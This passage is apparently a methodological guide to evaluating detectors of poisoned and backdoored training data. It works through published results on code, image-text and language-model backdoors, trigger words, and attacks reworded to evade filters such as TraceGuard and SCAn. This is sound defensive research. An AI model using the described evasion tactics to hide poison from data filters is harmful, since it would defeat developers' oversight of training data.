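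A better measure of the judge is the share it flags of the clean files it reads. In the SIMPLE/jinja2 test, this is 40 of about 480, or about 8%. Across all 24 combinations, it ranges from about 5% to 15%. The clean files it reads are those most similar to the unsafe snippet, so this rate is not bad, but it is over 100 times the overall FPR.

Gao and colleagues also varied K in the jinja2 case, reporting only the share of poison missed. To estimate precision as well, suppose that the judge flags one in 12 of the clean files it reads at every K. For the SIMPLE attack this gives:

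| K | Poison missed | Highest possible FPR | Estimated clean files flagged | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 7% | 0.31% | 19 | 49% |
| 500 | 1% | 0.63% | 40 (actual) | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1.25% | 82 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 2.5% | 165 | 11% |
| 5,000 | 3% | 6.25% | 415 | 4.5% |

The last three precision estimates are probably too low, because files further down the ranking resemble the snippet less and the judge should flag fewer of them. The estimate for K = 250 is probably too high for the opposite reason. Still, raising K from 500 to 1,000 would recover at most one more poisoned file in five tests and might double the number of clean files flagged.

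The share of poison missed rises again above K = 1,000. The ranking stage can't be the cause, because the top 5,000 include everything in the top 1,000. GPT-4.1 must have rejected some files that it had accepted in another run. The change is small (3% of 20 files is 0.6 of a file), but it shows that a judge's verdicts can vary on the same evidence.

#### Eight million clean files

Gao and colleagues also ran a larger test on 8 million clean files and 8 million poisoned ones. CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the poisoned files, and the paper again reports an FPR of 0.00. With K = 500, the FPR cannot exceed 0.00625%, so any judge would have produced the same figure.

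Precision in this test could therefore be anything from about 4%, if the judge flagged all 500 files, to 100%. If CodeTracer again flagged 40 clean files, precision would still be 33%, but it may have flagged more. In the smaller corpus, about one clean file in 2,000 was similar enough to the poison for the judge to flag it. A corpus 100 times as large would contain about 4,000 such files if it had the same mix of code, which is more than enough to fill the 500-file list. The low miss rate suggests that the poisoned files outranked nearly all of these, but clean files that the judge would flag could still fill the remaining 480 places.

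The false positive rate also depends on where the files came from. The GitHub collection behind the main test has only about 1.08 million files, so most of the 8 million must be repeats or come from elsewhere. If they contain less web code than the original files, fewer of them will resemble the poison. The number of clean files flagged would resolve most of this uncertainty, and evaluators should always report it next to the rate.

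### Running the detector on a corpus with no poison

The simplest test for false positives is to run the whole detection pipeline on a corpus without planted documents. Every document it flags is then a false positive, unless the corpus already contains poisoned documents from another source. The pipeline should run exactly as it would on a suspect corpus, including any step that chooses a cutoff from the data.

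*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran this control on its detector for labelled images. The detector needs a few trusted images of each class (30 in the main tests) and a classifier trained on the suspect data. For each suspect image, it finds the blend of trusted images from the same class whose activations are closest to its own, and subtracts that blend. If many images in a class share a trigger, what remains should shift in a common direction. The detector first selects the classes in which this shift is unusually strong, then flags the images in them that lie far along that direction.

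| Dataset | Attacks | TPR | FPR | FPR without the class check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.7% | 2.0% | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 56% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 63% |

On the unpoisoned versions of all three datasets, SCR selected no class and removed no images. Without the class check, it would examine every class and discard about half of the clean images (last column), because it can find some common direction in almost any set of images.

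The clean result is encouraging, but it comes from only three trials of the class check on a whole dataset. Three trials without a false alarm are statistically compatible with false alarms on up to 63% of clean datasets. Testing more clean datasets, or different random parts of a large one, would give a tighter limit. SCR also assumes that the attacker targets a single class, which then stands out from the others. Web documents don't come in classes, so a text version would have to group them in some other way, perhaps by topic or source.

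TraceGuard fails the same control. Over 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean pairs. On unpoisoned data, it removed 5% to 10% of the pairs from a single source and 20% of the pairs from a mixture of four sources. This is partly because it removes something from every corpus. It looks for a natural point at which to split the suspicious pairs from the rest, and if it finds none, it removes the smallest share in a fixed list. Like any pipeline with a fixed cutoff, it needs a separate rule for deciding that a corpus is clean.

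*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) includes a control for an audit that tests fine-tuned language models for poisoned tasks. It ran the audit on 48 clean models with three random seeds and got one, two and one false alarms, a false positive rate of 2% to 4% per model rather than per document.

A tracer starts from a bad output, so it can't run on a clean corpus alone. Gao and colleagues assume that every report comes from a real attack, but a model trained only on clean files will also sometimes write insecure code, because programmers do. An evaluator could give the tracer one of these outputs and count the files it flags. None of those files would be poisoned, so a long list would show that the tracer can't distinguish an attack from ordinary insecure code in the training data.

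### Auditing the clean documents that a detector flags

Some flagged documents without a poison label may not be mistakes, so someone should read them, or a random sample if there are too many. Each one will usually fall into one of three groups:

- harmless documents, which are ordinary false positives
- unrecorded poison, planted by an unknown attacker or by the evaluator, whose record went missing
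- documents that nobody planted but that contain the same unsafe pattern.

CodeTracer's 40 files probably include many from the last group. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three flaws are common in ordinary code, and that a low FPR means little unless some of the clean files resemble the poisoned ones. The judge checks only for the flaw, so it cannot distinguish careless code from planted code.

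Suppose that reviewers read the 40 files and find two that are unrecorded poison, 26 in which a programmer made the same mistake, and 12 that are harmless. If we round the poisoned files found to 20, there are 60 flagged files, and precision depends on which of them count as correct:

| What counts as correct | Correct files | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded poison only | 20 of 60 | 33% |
| All poison | 22 of 60 | 37% |
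| All files with the flaw | 48 of 60 | 80% |

The precision is 37% for finding poison and 80% for finding insecure code. A developer may care about the second figure, since a model can learn to write insecure code from both poisoned files and clean files that contain it. A paper can report both figures if it labels each one.

The choice of ruling also affects recall. Under the second ruling, there are at least 22 poisoned files. Two of them were flagged but missing from the records, so there may be more unrecorded poisoned files among the unflagged ones. Under the third ruling, calculating recall requires an estimate of how many unflagged files have the flaw, which reviewers can only get by reading a sample of them. A detector with 80% precision for insecure code might still have found only a small part of the insecure code.

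An audit limited to flagged documents can also only raise the detector's precision, because it turns false positives into true positives and never the reverse. To keep the audit fair, the evaluator can mix flagged documents with random unflagged ones and known poison, and hide the labels and scores from the reviewers. At least two people should judge each document, using criteria written down before they start. Even careful reviewers will disagree on some cases. The raters for *PreAct-Bench*, who scored records of behaviour from 0 to 5, had an agreement score of 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

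Reviewers may not be able to tell from a document's text whether somebody planted it. The account that published it, the date, and whether near-copies appeared elsewhere at the same time are better evidence. Several files that share an odd phrase and come from new accounts deserve more suspicion than one careless script in an old repository. If the evidence stays unclear, the reviewers can mark the document as undecided, and the evaluator can report precision twice, counting the undecided documents first as clean and then as poisoned.

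A large number of false positives makes the audit less certain. On the corpus of 100 million documents, the example detector flags about 100,000 documents that are recorded as clean. If reviewers read a random 300 of these and find three that are poisoned, the best estimate is that 1,000 of the 100,000 are unrecorded poison, with a 95% interval from about 340 to 2,900. Even the lower end of that interval is more than the 250 poisoned documents that the evaluator planted.

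An audit may also explain the false alarms. In *Localize-and-Detect*, three of the four false alarms came from one model that the researchers had fine-tuned to write sentences from tables. It used the word "record" in at least 89 of its 90 responses, while the original model never did. The audit wrongly flagged this habit as a planted bias. A developer who knows this can add similar models to the clean test set.

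### False-positive rates by source, language and topic

The overall FPR can be low even when the FPR for one group of documents is high. Suppose a corpus has 98,000 clean documents in English and 2,000 in Welsh, and the detector flags 200 of the English ones and 800 of the Welsh ones. The overall FPR is 1%, but it is about 0.2% for English and 40% for Welsh. A developer who deleted the flagged documents would hardly notice losing 1% of the clean documents, but a model trained on the rest would learn much less Welsh.

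Clean documents that resemble the poison are at risk of being flagged. A detector that finds documents that switch from English to French, like the broadband notice in Gaperon, could also flag language lessons, translated contracts and websites from Quebec. One that finds insecure code may flag security tutorials, which include bad code to warn against it.

TraceGuard's clean mixture shows how uneven the rates can be. It contained equal numbers of examples from four public datasets:

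| Source | FPR when filtered alone | FPR in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.0% | 41.4% |
| CIRR | not tested | 25.8% |
| COCO, training part | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Whole mixture | | 20.0% |

The false positive rate for CC3M is about eight times as high in the mixture as it is alone, although the filter and its settings are the same. TraceGuard compares each example with the rest of the corpus, so an example can look unusual just because most of the others come from other sources. The developer therefore has to measure rates by group on the full training mixture.

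SCR has a similar problem within a dataset. One attack on CIFAR-10 poisoned 1% of all images, all in one of the ten classes, so 10% of that class was poisoned. SCR's overall FPR averaged 2.44%. In an illustrated run of this attack, only the attacked class passed the class check, so all the false positives must have been in that class. If this also holds for the average, SCR flagged about 27% of the class's clean images, although its threshold was calibrated on trusted images to flag about 1%.

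Research on other filters gives reason to compare false positives across groups of people as well. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters that remove undesirable text before pretraining, using web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. The filters disproportionately removed mentions of marginalised groups, and human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged content. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that filters against harmful text also reduce the representation of vulnerable groups in the data. *Data Caricatures* (2025) extends such tests to dialect, running 16 filters on African American Language from the web, social media, song lyrics and dialogues.

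None of these filters is designed to detect poison, so their rates do not apply to poison detectors. But a poison detector that relies on unusual wording could easily flag dialect in the same way. An evaluator can check for this by labelling the clean documents by language, dialect, source and topic before the test.

False positive rates measured on small groups are imprecise. If the detector flags none of 50 clean documents in a group, its true false positive rate there could still be as high as about 6%. When there are many groups, some will also have high measured rates by chance. With 40 groups of 500 clean documents and a true rate of 0.1% in each, about four groups would have two or more flagged documents, which gives a measured rate at least four times the true one. The evaluator should report the counts for each group and retest any group with a suspiciously high rate on new documents.

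The rates by group can also be used to predict precision on a different corpus, by weighting each group's FPR by its share of the clean documents there. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much the mix can matter. With 2% of cases being attacks, one detector's precision was 11.7% when all the other cases were ordinary, 7.6% when 27% of them were hard negatives, and 3.9% when all of them were. These figures imply that the FPR on hard negatives was a little over three times the FPR on ordinary cases. Testing on a corpus with many hard negatives therefore underestimates precision on ordinary web text, and testing without any overestimates it on a corpus full of them.

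## Judging recall from a known set of poisoned documents

Recall on documents that the evaluator planted estimates how well a detector finds poison made in the same way. A detector with 98% recall on those documents may still miss every document that an attacker poisons by a different method.

Small changes to an attack can greatly reduce a filter's recall. Li and colleagues adapted several attacks to evade TraceGuard, their filter for image-text pairs, which looks partly for phrases that recur across the corpus. TraceGuard normally found all the poison from the Text-Guided Backdoor attack, but recall fell to 12.7% when the poison used two alternative wordings. For another attack, BadCLIP++, changing the images and using four wordings cut recall from 100% to 1%. However, even without a filter, this version succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 87% for the original.

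How a developer trains on the poisoned documents can also affect detection. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested methods that judge whole models and found that backdoors were harder to detect when training was either more aggressive or more conservative than the default. Document detectors that rely on a trained model's gradients or activations may have the same weakness, so an evaluator should record the training settings along with the attack.

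### Recall for each attack

Suppose a detector finds 98 of 100 documents that contain a fixed trigger phrase, but none of 10 documents whose trigger is a style of writing.

| Attack | Found | Missed | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 98 of 100 | 2 | 98% | 93–99% |
| Writing style | 0 of 10 | 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| Both pooled | 98 of 110 | 12 | 89% | 82–94% |

The detector cannot find documents from one of the attacks, though its pooled recall of 89% makes it look like a good detector with a few misses. Neither attack's recall falls inside the pooled interval. The pooled recall also depends on how many documents of each kind the evaluator planted, and would be 49% with 100 of each.

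Giving every attack equal weight removes that dependence, but the average can still be unlike the recall on any single attack. Li and colleagues also tested CLIPScore, which measures how well a caption fits its image, on their 19 attacks. Its mean recall was 36.5%, but it found at least 93% of the poison on six attacks and at most 27% on the other 13.

Confusion Training, a detector from Qi and colleagues, shows how much the choice of summary matters. It trains a model on the suspect images and on trusted images with random wrong labels. The wrong labels keep the model from learning what normal images look like, but the model still learns the trigger. The detector flags the suspect images whose labels match the model's predictions.

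Yang and colleagues tested Confusion Training against nine attacks on the Tiny ImageNet dataset. The method found at least 85% of the poison from eight attacks and none from the ninth, BAAT, which uses features of the picture's content as triggers. Mean recall across the nine attacks was 87%, but pooling all the poisoned images would give 97%, because BAAT contributed few of them. Someone worried about an unknown attacker needs to see the worst-case recall, which was 0%.

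Pooling recall across attacks does little harm when a detector performs about equally well on every attack. In *PIDS-Bench*, one fine-tuned detector's recall ranged from 95.8% to 100% across six types of prompt injection. Readers can see that recall varied so little only because the paper reports it for each type.

The number of missed documents belongs in the results as well, because a similar recall can leave very different amounts of poison behind. Yang and colleagues tested SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, on CIFAR-10. It found 94.8% of the poison from the BadNets attack and 95.3% from FTrojan. Since FTrojan poisoned five times as many images, SPECTRE missed about 118 of them, compared with 26 for BadNets. (How many missed documents can still do harm is a question for retraining.)

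A poisoned document without a usable verdict should count as missed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) applies this rule to a classifier of malicious prompts, counting a missed detection when the classifier answers a malicious prompt with neither of the two permitted labels.

Measured worst-case recall tends to be too low because it is the lowest of many noisy measurements. Suppose a detector's true recall is 90% on each of 20 attacks, and the evaluator plants ten documents per attack. The detector then has a 77% chance of finding seven or fewer of the ten documents for at least one attack. The evaluator should give an interval for recall on the worst attack and test the detector on that attack again with new documents.

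### Confidence intervals

The usual textbook interval for a percentage fails when a detector finds everything. For 20 of 20 it runs from 100% to 100%, as if 20 documents could prove perfect recall. The Wilson interval avoids this. If the detector finds h of M planted documents, the 95% interval is

(h + z²/2 ± z × √(h(M − h)/M + z²/4)) / (M + z²), with z = 1.96

When the detector finds all M documents, the lower limit simplifies to M / (M + 3.84).

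| Found | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| 98 of 100 | 98% | 93–99% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96–100% |
| 381 of 381 | 100% | 99–100% |

A detector that finds all 20 planted documents could still miss about one in six poisoned documents. Showing that recall is at least 99% for one attack takes 381 planted documents with no misses.

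A narrow interval still applies only to the kind of attack tested. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks on the stored memory of AI agents. On six language models, it caught all 1,439 successful attacks, which gives a recall interval of 99.7% to 100%. On another model, the attacks bypassed the memory, and the detector gave every successful attack a lower score than every session in which no data leaked.

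### Near-copies are not independent tests

The formula for the effective number of queries also shows how little near-copies from one template add to a test of recall. If each template produces m documents and the correlation between their results is r,

effective number of documents = M / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose the evaluator plants 100 documents, 20 from each of five templates, and r is 0.9. These documents provide about as much information as 5.5 independent ones. If the detector finds all 100, the lower limit is about 59%, compared with 96% if the documents were independent. The evaluator also can't estimate r from a perfect result, because the outcomes do not vary. The cautious choice is to count each template as one test, so that finding all five gives a lower limit of 57%.

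A large test set can hide this kind of repetition. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates detectors of jailbreak prompts. One public set of attack prompts contained essentially the same request many times, with different strings of characters at the end. The researchers replaced it with 850 prompts that each make a different request. These prompts are a much better test of whether a detector copes with new requests, but they all still use one attack method.

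The perfect recall in *GradSentry* has a similar limit. The detector found all the poison in each of 16 tests, which combined four question-answering datasets with four attacks. The triggers ranged from rare tokens to a biblical writing style, but every attack trained the model to produce the same output, an invitation to click a malicious link. *GradSentry* calculates its score from the gradient of the model's output layer, which depends directly on the words of the response, so the shared wording may explain much of the result.

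For one of the datasets, a rival method's recall figures are consistent with a total of 340 poisoned examples. Finding all 340 would give an interval for recall of 98.9% to 100%, which is a reasonable estimate for more examples with the same payload. The 16 tests together count as only one observation for estimating recall on other payloads.

Poisoned documents in the same training run can also be found or missed together. Qi and colleagues ran each of their tests three times and report that SentiNet, an older detector, found an average of 34.0% of the poison from one attack, with a standard deviation of 57.1 percentage points. Three percentages with that average can vary that much only if one is close to 100% and the other two are close to zero. A better estimate would have required more runs, since planting more poisoned images in each run would hardly have helped.

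### Holding out whole attack families

An evaluator who holds out one attack family gets a single estimate of recall on unfamiliar attacks. To get an estimate for every family, the evaluator can hold out each one in turn and tune the detector and its threshold on the others.

Testing on new examples from familiar sources can make a detector look far better than it is. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one classifier of malicious prompts had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.997 on separate test sets from the same sources. When the researchers held out whole datasets, the area fell to 0.912. The share of malicious-harmless pairs in which the classifier scored the harmless prompt as more likely to be malicious thus rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

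Poison detectors have also failed on attacks unlike those they were built for. Qi and colleagues tested SCAn, which separates poisoned from clean images by their activations, against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. It found between 88% and 100% of the poison for eight of them and 0% for the other three. Those three were designed to make poisoned images look clean to this type of detector.

Confusion Training did better in the same paper, finding at least 94% of the poison in all 20 tests on two datasets. In the later comparison by Yang and colleagues, it found none of the poison in six of 30 tests. Four of those failures involved attacks that were not among the 20 earlier tests. But one of the six was Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, where Qi and colleagues had measured 96% recall. Confusion Training also caught some of the same attacks on other datasets. Unfamiliar attacks are probably only part of the explanation,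 since the settings may have differed and Yang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method.

Recall was also low on fine-tuning text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) introduces poison that makes a model reveal private training data and looks like ordinary examples on the same topics. Most configurations of the four existing filters it tested, including a language-model judge, found none of the poison. The perplexity filter in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, which caught none of the poisoned tweets, found only 2.8% of the poisoned exam questions at the same 5% false-positive limit, fewer than flagging 5% of the examples at random would be expected to find.

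Recall does not always fall when a detector is tested on a family of attacks left out of its training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn. Its detector caught 99.9% of the attacks from one family and all of the attacks from the others, with no false positives. But all four families try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so training on three of them may have helped the detector recognize the fourth.

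For claims about new attacks, the sample size is the number of attack families. If a detector works well on four of four families, the lower limit of the Wilson interval for the share of families it can handle is only 51%. TraceGuard found at least 90% of the poison for all 19 attacks in its main comparison. Even if we treat all 19 as unfamiliar, the lower limit is 83%. This also assumes that future attacks resemble a random sample of the tested ones. That assumption is generous, because an attacker can read the paper and choose a different attack.

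### When some of the poison is unknown

Recall is harder to measure in a corpus that somebody else poisoned, because nobody has the full list of poisoned documents. Reviewers can read the documents that the detectors flagged, but they also need to estimate how many poisoned ones the detectors missed.

#### Pooled labels

Researchers who evaluate search engines have long had this problem, since no one can read a whole collection for every query. The Text Retrieval Conference, which began in 1992, used a method called pooling, in which assessors read the top results from each competing system and treated everything else as irrelevant.

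Suppose reviewers pool the poisoned documents found by two detectors. Detector A found 60 and detector B found 50, with 40 in common, so the pool contains 70. Against this pool, A has a recall of 60/70, or 86%, and B has a recall of 50/70, or 71%. These figures are upper limits, because any poisoned documents that both detectors missed would increase the total.

Pooled recall also overstates the recall of the detectors that supplied the pool. Twenty of the documents are on the list only because A found them, and each one counts toward A's recall. It is fairer to score each detector on the documents the other found. A found 40 of B's 50, or 80%, and B found 40 of A's 60, or 67%.

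A new detector has the opposite problem, because any poison it finds outside the pool counts as a false positive until someone reads it. Reviewers should therefore read the new detector's flagged documents and recalculate recall for all the detectors with the larger pool.

#### Sampling the unflagged documents

When poison is rare, reading a random sample of the unflagged documents reveals very little about what the detector missed. If reviewers read 3,000 of these documents and find no poison, up to about 0.1% of the unflagged documents could still be poisoned, which is 100,000 documents in a corpus of 100 million. If the detector had found 250 poisoned documents, its recall could be anything from 0.25% to 100%.

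Finding one poisoned document in the sample would still leave the number of missed documents very uncertain. The best estimate would be about 33,000, with an interval from roughly 6,000 to 190,000.

To show that no more than 250 poisoned documents remain, reviewers would need to read about 1.2 million documents without finding a poisoned one. At two minutes each, this would take 40,000 hours. A language model could read them faster, but if it wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, people would still have to check 1,200 documents. It might also miss the same poisoned documents as the detector.

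Sampling is more useful just below the cutoff. If reviewers read 3,000 of the next 10,000 documents in the ranking and find no poison, those 10,000 probably contain at most about ten poisoned documents, so a slightly longer list would add little. The sample doesn't rule out an attack that the detector fails to recognise at all, because the attack's documents could be anywhere in the ranking.

#### Capture-recapture

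The overlap between the documents that two detectors flag can be used to estimate the total number of poisoned documents. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Detector A found 80% of the documents that B found. If A also found 80% of all the poison, then its 60 documents are 80% of the total:

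estimated total = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The detectors found 70 different documents between them and probably both missed about five, for an estimated total of 75. The estimated recall is 80% for A, 67% for B and 93% for the two together. Chance alone gives the total a 95% interval of about 70 to 81. Reviewers need to remove false positives before making the estimate, because the two detectors may flag different clean documents, which would inflate the total.

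The calculation assumes that the detectors miss documents independently, which is often wrong. Suppose the corpus contains another 50 poisoned documents from an attack that neither detector recognises. The three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 75, but the true total is 125. Detector A's recall is then 48% rather than the estimated 80%.

The recalls that Yang and colleagues measured show how large the error can be. Two of the detectors they tested, FLARE and AGPD, each found 97.8% of the poison from the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 and none from BAAT. On the BPP attack, FLARE found 2% and AGPD 97%, while on an attack called LC, FLARE found 100% and AGPD 0%. Imagine two corpora with 1,000 poisoned images each, 500 from each of two attacks. If the detectors kept the same recalls, and their misses were independent within each attack, the estimates would be:

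| Attacks in the corpus | FLARE finds | AGPD finds | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended and BAAT | 489 | 489 | 478 | 500 | 1,000 |
| BPP and LC | 510 | 485 | 9.7 | 25,500 | 1,000 |

With Blended and BAAT, both detectors miss the same attack, so their results agree almost perfectly and the estimated total includes only half of the poisoned images. FLARE's estimated recall is therefore 98%, while its true recall is 49%. With BPP and LC, the detectors find almost entirely different images. The small overlap makes the estimated total far too high, so FLARE's estimated recall is 2%, while its true recall is 51%.

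Underestimating the number of poisoned documents is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a low estimate makes a contaminated corpus look nearly clean. An underestimate is also likely when both detectors rely on similar signals, such as two kinds of gradient score. Pairing a gradient method with a language model that reads the text should reduce the problem. The evaluator can also test the calculation on planted poison, where the true total is known. If the estimate is too low there, the two detectors tend to miss the same documents.

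A third detector can reveal that two others tend to find the same documents, but the counts don't include poisoned documents that all the detectors miss. When the detectors are similar, it is therefore safer to treat the estimated total as a minimum, and the recall calculated from it as a maximum.

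## Testing whether the detector shares information with the labels

A detector can find every planted document in a test and still be bad at finding poison. Suppose an evaluator inserts one word into 100 documents, labels them poisoned, and scores a detector that searches for that word. Recall is 100% because both used the same word, but it could be 0% on documents poisoned in another way. This is label sharing, in which the detector uses information that also produced the labels, so its agreement with them does not show that it can detect poison.

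Medical researchers use the term "incorporation bias" for a closely related fault. Suppose a study scores a blood test for heart failure against the diagnoses of a panel of doctors who see the test result before they decide. If the doctors are unsure about 40% of the patients and follow the blood test for those, even a test no more accurate than a coin toss will match their diagnoses 70% of the time (all of the 40% and half of the other 60%). If the doctors never see the result, the match rate falls to 50%.

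Security researchers make similar mistakes. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reports that ten pitfalls are widespread in the use of machine learning for security and warns that they can make a system look better than it is.

In tests of poison detectors, the labels normally come from the evaluator's record of what they planted, so the detector seldom produces them. Any information the detector shares with the labels usually reaches it through the query, the source of the text, a language model or a public benchmark.

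### The trigger in the query

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a ParityTransformer retrieval test in which all 100 poisoned documents and all 120 triggered queries contain the inserted word "deploy". None of the three signals was a plain string search, so the results don't show how well a search for that word alone would have performed.

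The score of a string search is easy to work out. Every document that contains "deploy" gets the same score, so if c clean documents also contain the word, the expected P@100 is 100/(100 + c). It depends on how common the word is among the 12,800 clean documents:

| Clean documents with "deploy" | c | Expected P@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13 | 88% |
| 1% | 128 | 44% |
| 5% | 640 | 14% |

Mack and colleagues describe their precision as low, so a string search may well have outperformed all three signals. A search for "deploy" followed by "confidential", the word the backdoor produces, would probably do better still, because few ordinary documents contain that pair.

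An investigator would first have to pick "deploy" out of a long query, which might be impossible with a single report. It is easy with 120 triggered and 120 background queries, since "deploy" occurs in all of the triggered ones and probably in few of the others. A fair comparison would therefore include both the string search, which an investigator with many reports could run, and an ordinary text search on the whole query, which an investigator with one report could run.

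The experiment still shows that the model's features preserve some trace of a single inserted word, since triggered queries retrieved more poison than background queries. The ranking used that trace without anyone naming the word. It is unclear whether the features also reflect the backdoor. For both kinds of sparse features, Mack and colleagues chose settings that take each feature's highest value within a 256-token window, so one feature that responds to "deploy" anywhere in the window might be enough to retrieve the poison. They could separate the two explanations by repeating the test on the model from before the poisoned fine-tuning. If that model's features retrieved just as much poison, they would only be matching the word.

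The reports that Gao and colleagues give to CodeTracer also contain the trigger. In their example, the user's prompt includes a comment about processing "the proper template", and the trigger of the SIMPLE attack is a comment with very similar wording. CodeTracer searches using only the unsafe snippet, but a text search for the comment might also find most of the poison. None of the ten rival methods in the main comparison is a plain text search.

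Gao and colleagues reject keyword matching because attackers can easily evade it by renaming things. That is a good reason not to rely on it in practice, but keyword matching would still be a useful baseline for showing how hard these particular attacks were to find.

### Poison and clean text from different sources

If the poisoned documents come from one template or language model and the clean ones from elsewhere, a detector can score well by recognising the source, as it could on the file-path corpus from Hu and colleagues.

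The CodeTracer test has a less obvious version of this problem. Gao and colleagues divided their GitHub files into two parts. They made the poison from files with the trigger's usual context, taken from the larger part, and drew the 80,000 clean files at random from the smaller part. For the jinja2 flaw, the poisoned files were therefore presumably all web code, while most of the clean files were not. If 1% of the clean files also build web pages from templates, a program that flags every such file, secure or not, would flag 800 clean files and all 20 poisoned ones. Its precision would be 2.4%, which is 98 times better than chance, even though it never checks for the flaw. Drawing the clean files only from those with the trigger's usual context would remove this advantage.

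Deduplication can also create a difference in source. If an evaluator deduplicates the clean text and then plants 100 documents from one template, nearly all the near-copies in the corpus will be poisoned, and a program that counts near-copies would find the poison. Running the deduplication filter again after planting prevents this.

### The same fault in membership inference

The best-documented case of this fault comes from research on membership inference, the task of determining whether a given text was in a model's training data. To test a membership inference attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Many developers don't publish their training data, so researchers have often collected the two groups afterwards, from different dates or places.

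Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to tell the groups apart without using the model at all. Their blind attacks beat the best published attack on all eight datasets they examined. These are five of the results:

| Dataset | Difference between members and non-members | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
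| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages from before 2017 or after 2023 | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books added before or after February 2019 | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, all months against one | Older papers appear only among the members | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI | A program translated the non-members' captions | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Papers from February or March 2023 | 2.5% | 2.7% |

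The percentages are true-positive rates, at a false-positive rate of 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others.

Some of the blind attacks were simple. For WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a text was before 2023 identified 52.3% of the members, more than the best published attack. A classifier that counted words identified 94.7% of them. For the larger arXiv set, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited only work from before 2022.

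The Project Gutenberg set shows how small the difference can be. The researchers who built it limited both groups to books published between 1850 and 1910, so that old-fashioned language would not reveal which books were members. But the site had changed the format of the notice at the front of its books, for example by changing link endings from ".htm" to ".html". Even when Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, they identified 16.6% of the members.

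On three of the eight datasets, the blind attacks beat the published ones by less than one percentage point. Most of the blind attacks also learned from labelled members and non-members, which some of the published attacks did not have. The published attacks may therefore have extracted some information from the models, but their scores on these datasets are not evidence of it, because the text alone was enough to score as well.

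#### What researchers did next

Two later benchmarks remove the difference between the groups. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models whose developers published the order of the training data. It picks a checkpoint partway through training and treats the texts before it as members and those after it as non-members. The two groups should be alike because the developers had shuffled the data. On one such split, blind classifiers had an area under the ROC curve between 0.490 and 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. The six published attacks also scored near chance, between 0.487 and 0.513.

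*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matches the groups instead. For each kind of text, it selects members whose word frequencies resemble those of the non-members, and also matches dates and text quality where possible. A blind word-count classifier averaged 0.50, while the best attacks averaged 0.68. Much of that signal came from curated maths problems, which were easier to detect than other text. Deliberately using mismatched members changed the attacks' scores by up to 0.42. Matching can therefore remove a shortcut without removing every real signal, and omitting it can change a score by more than the effect being measured.

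Many researchers still use flawed datasets. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports that blind tests found severe differences in most of the recent text and image benchmarks tested. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) includes results on WikiMIA and a newer version that probably has the same time gap, and explains that few other benchmarks exist for models with secret training data.

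### One model family as writer, labeller and judge

A language model may now write the poisoned documents for these tests, check that each one expresses the intended behaviour, and later read the corpus as the detector. If models from the same family do all three, they may identify the behaviour by the same features, and the test then measures how consistent they are with each other.

Suppose a model writes 100 poisoned documents, then checks them and rejects 20 as unclear. A judge from the same model family finds all of the remaining 80, so its recall on those is 100%. An attacker would not have removed the 20 unclear documents, and if the judge misses them, its recall on the full set is 80%.

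CodeTracer's labels come from the record of which files were planted, so GPT-4.1 does not decide which files count as poisoned. But the attacker plants files that contain an unsafe behaviour, and GPT-4.1, as the judge, checks whether each file contains the same unsafe behaviour as the reported output. On this corpus, the two criteria select almost the same files, unless a clean file happens to contain that behaviour.

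Gao and colleagues use a language model because they expect the responsible files to contain the same behaviour as the bad output, even when the code looks different. They also assume that nobody kept the gradients from training, so influence scores are not available. Both are sensible reasons to build the tool this way, but they don't make the test harder.

Help Net Security cautions about clean files that don't resemble the poison, and also notes that GPT-4.1 performs two of the three stages. The reliance on GPT-4.1 is probably the smaller problem, because Gao and colleagues repeated the jinja2 test with five other language models, including Llama-3.1-70B from a different developer, and report strong results with all of them. A quirk of GPT-4.1 is therefore unlikely to explain the low miss rate.

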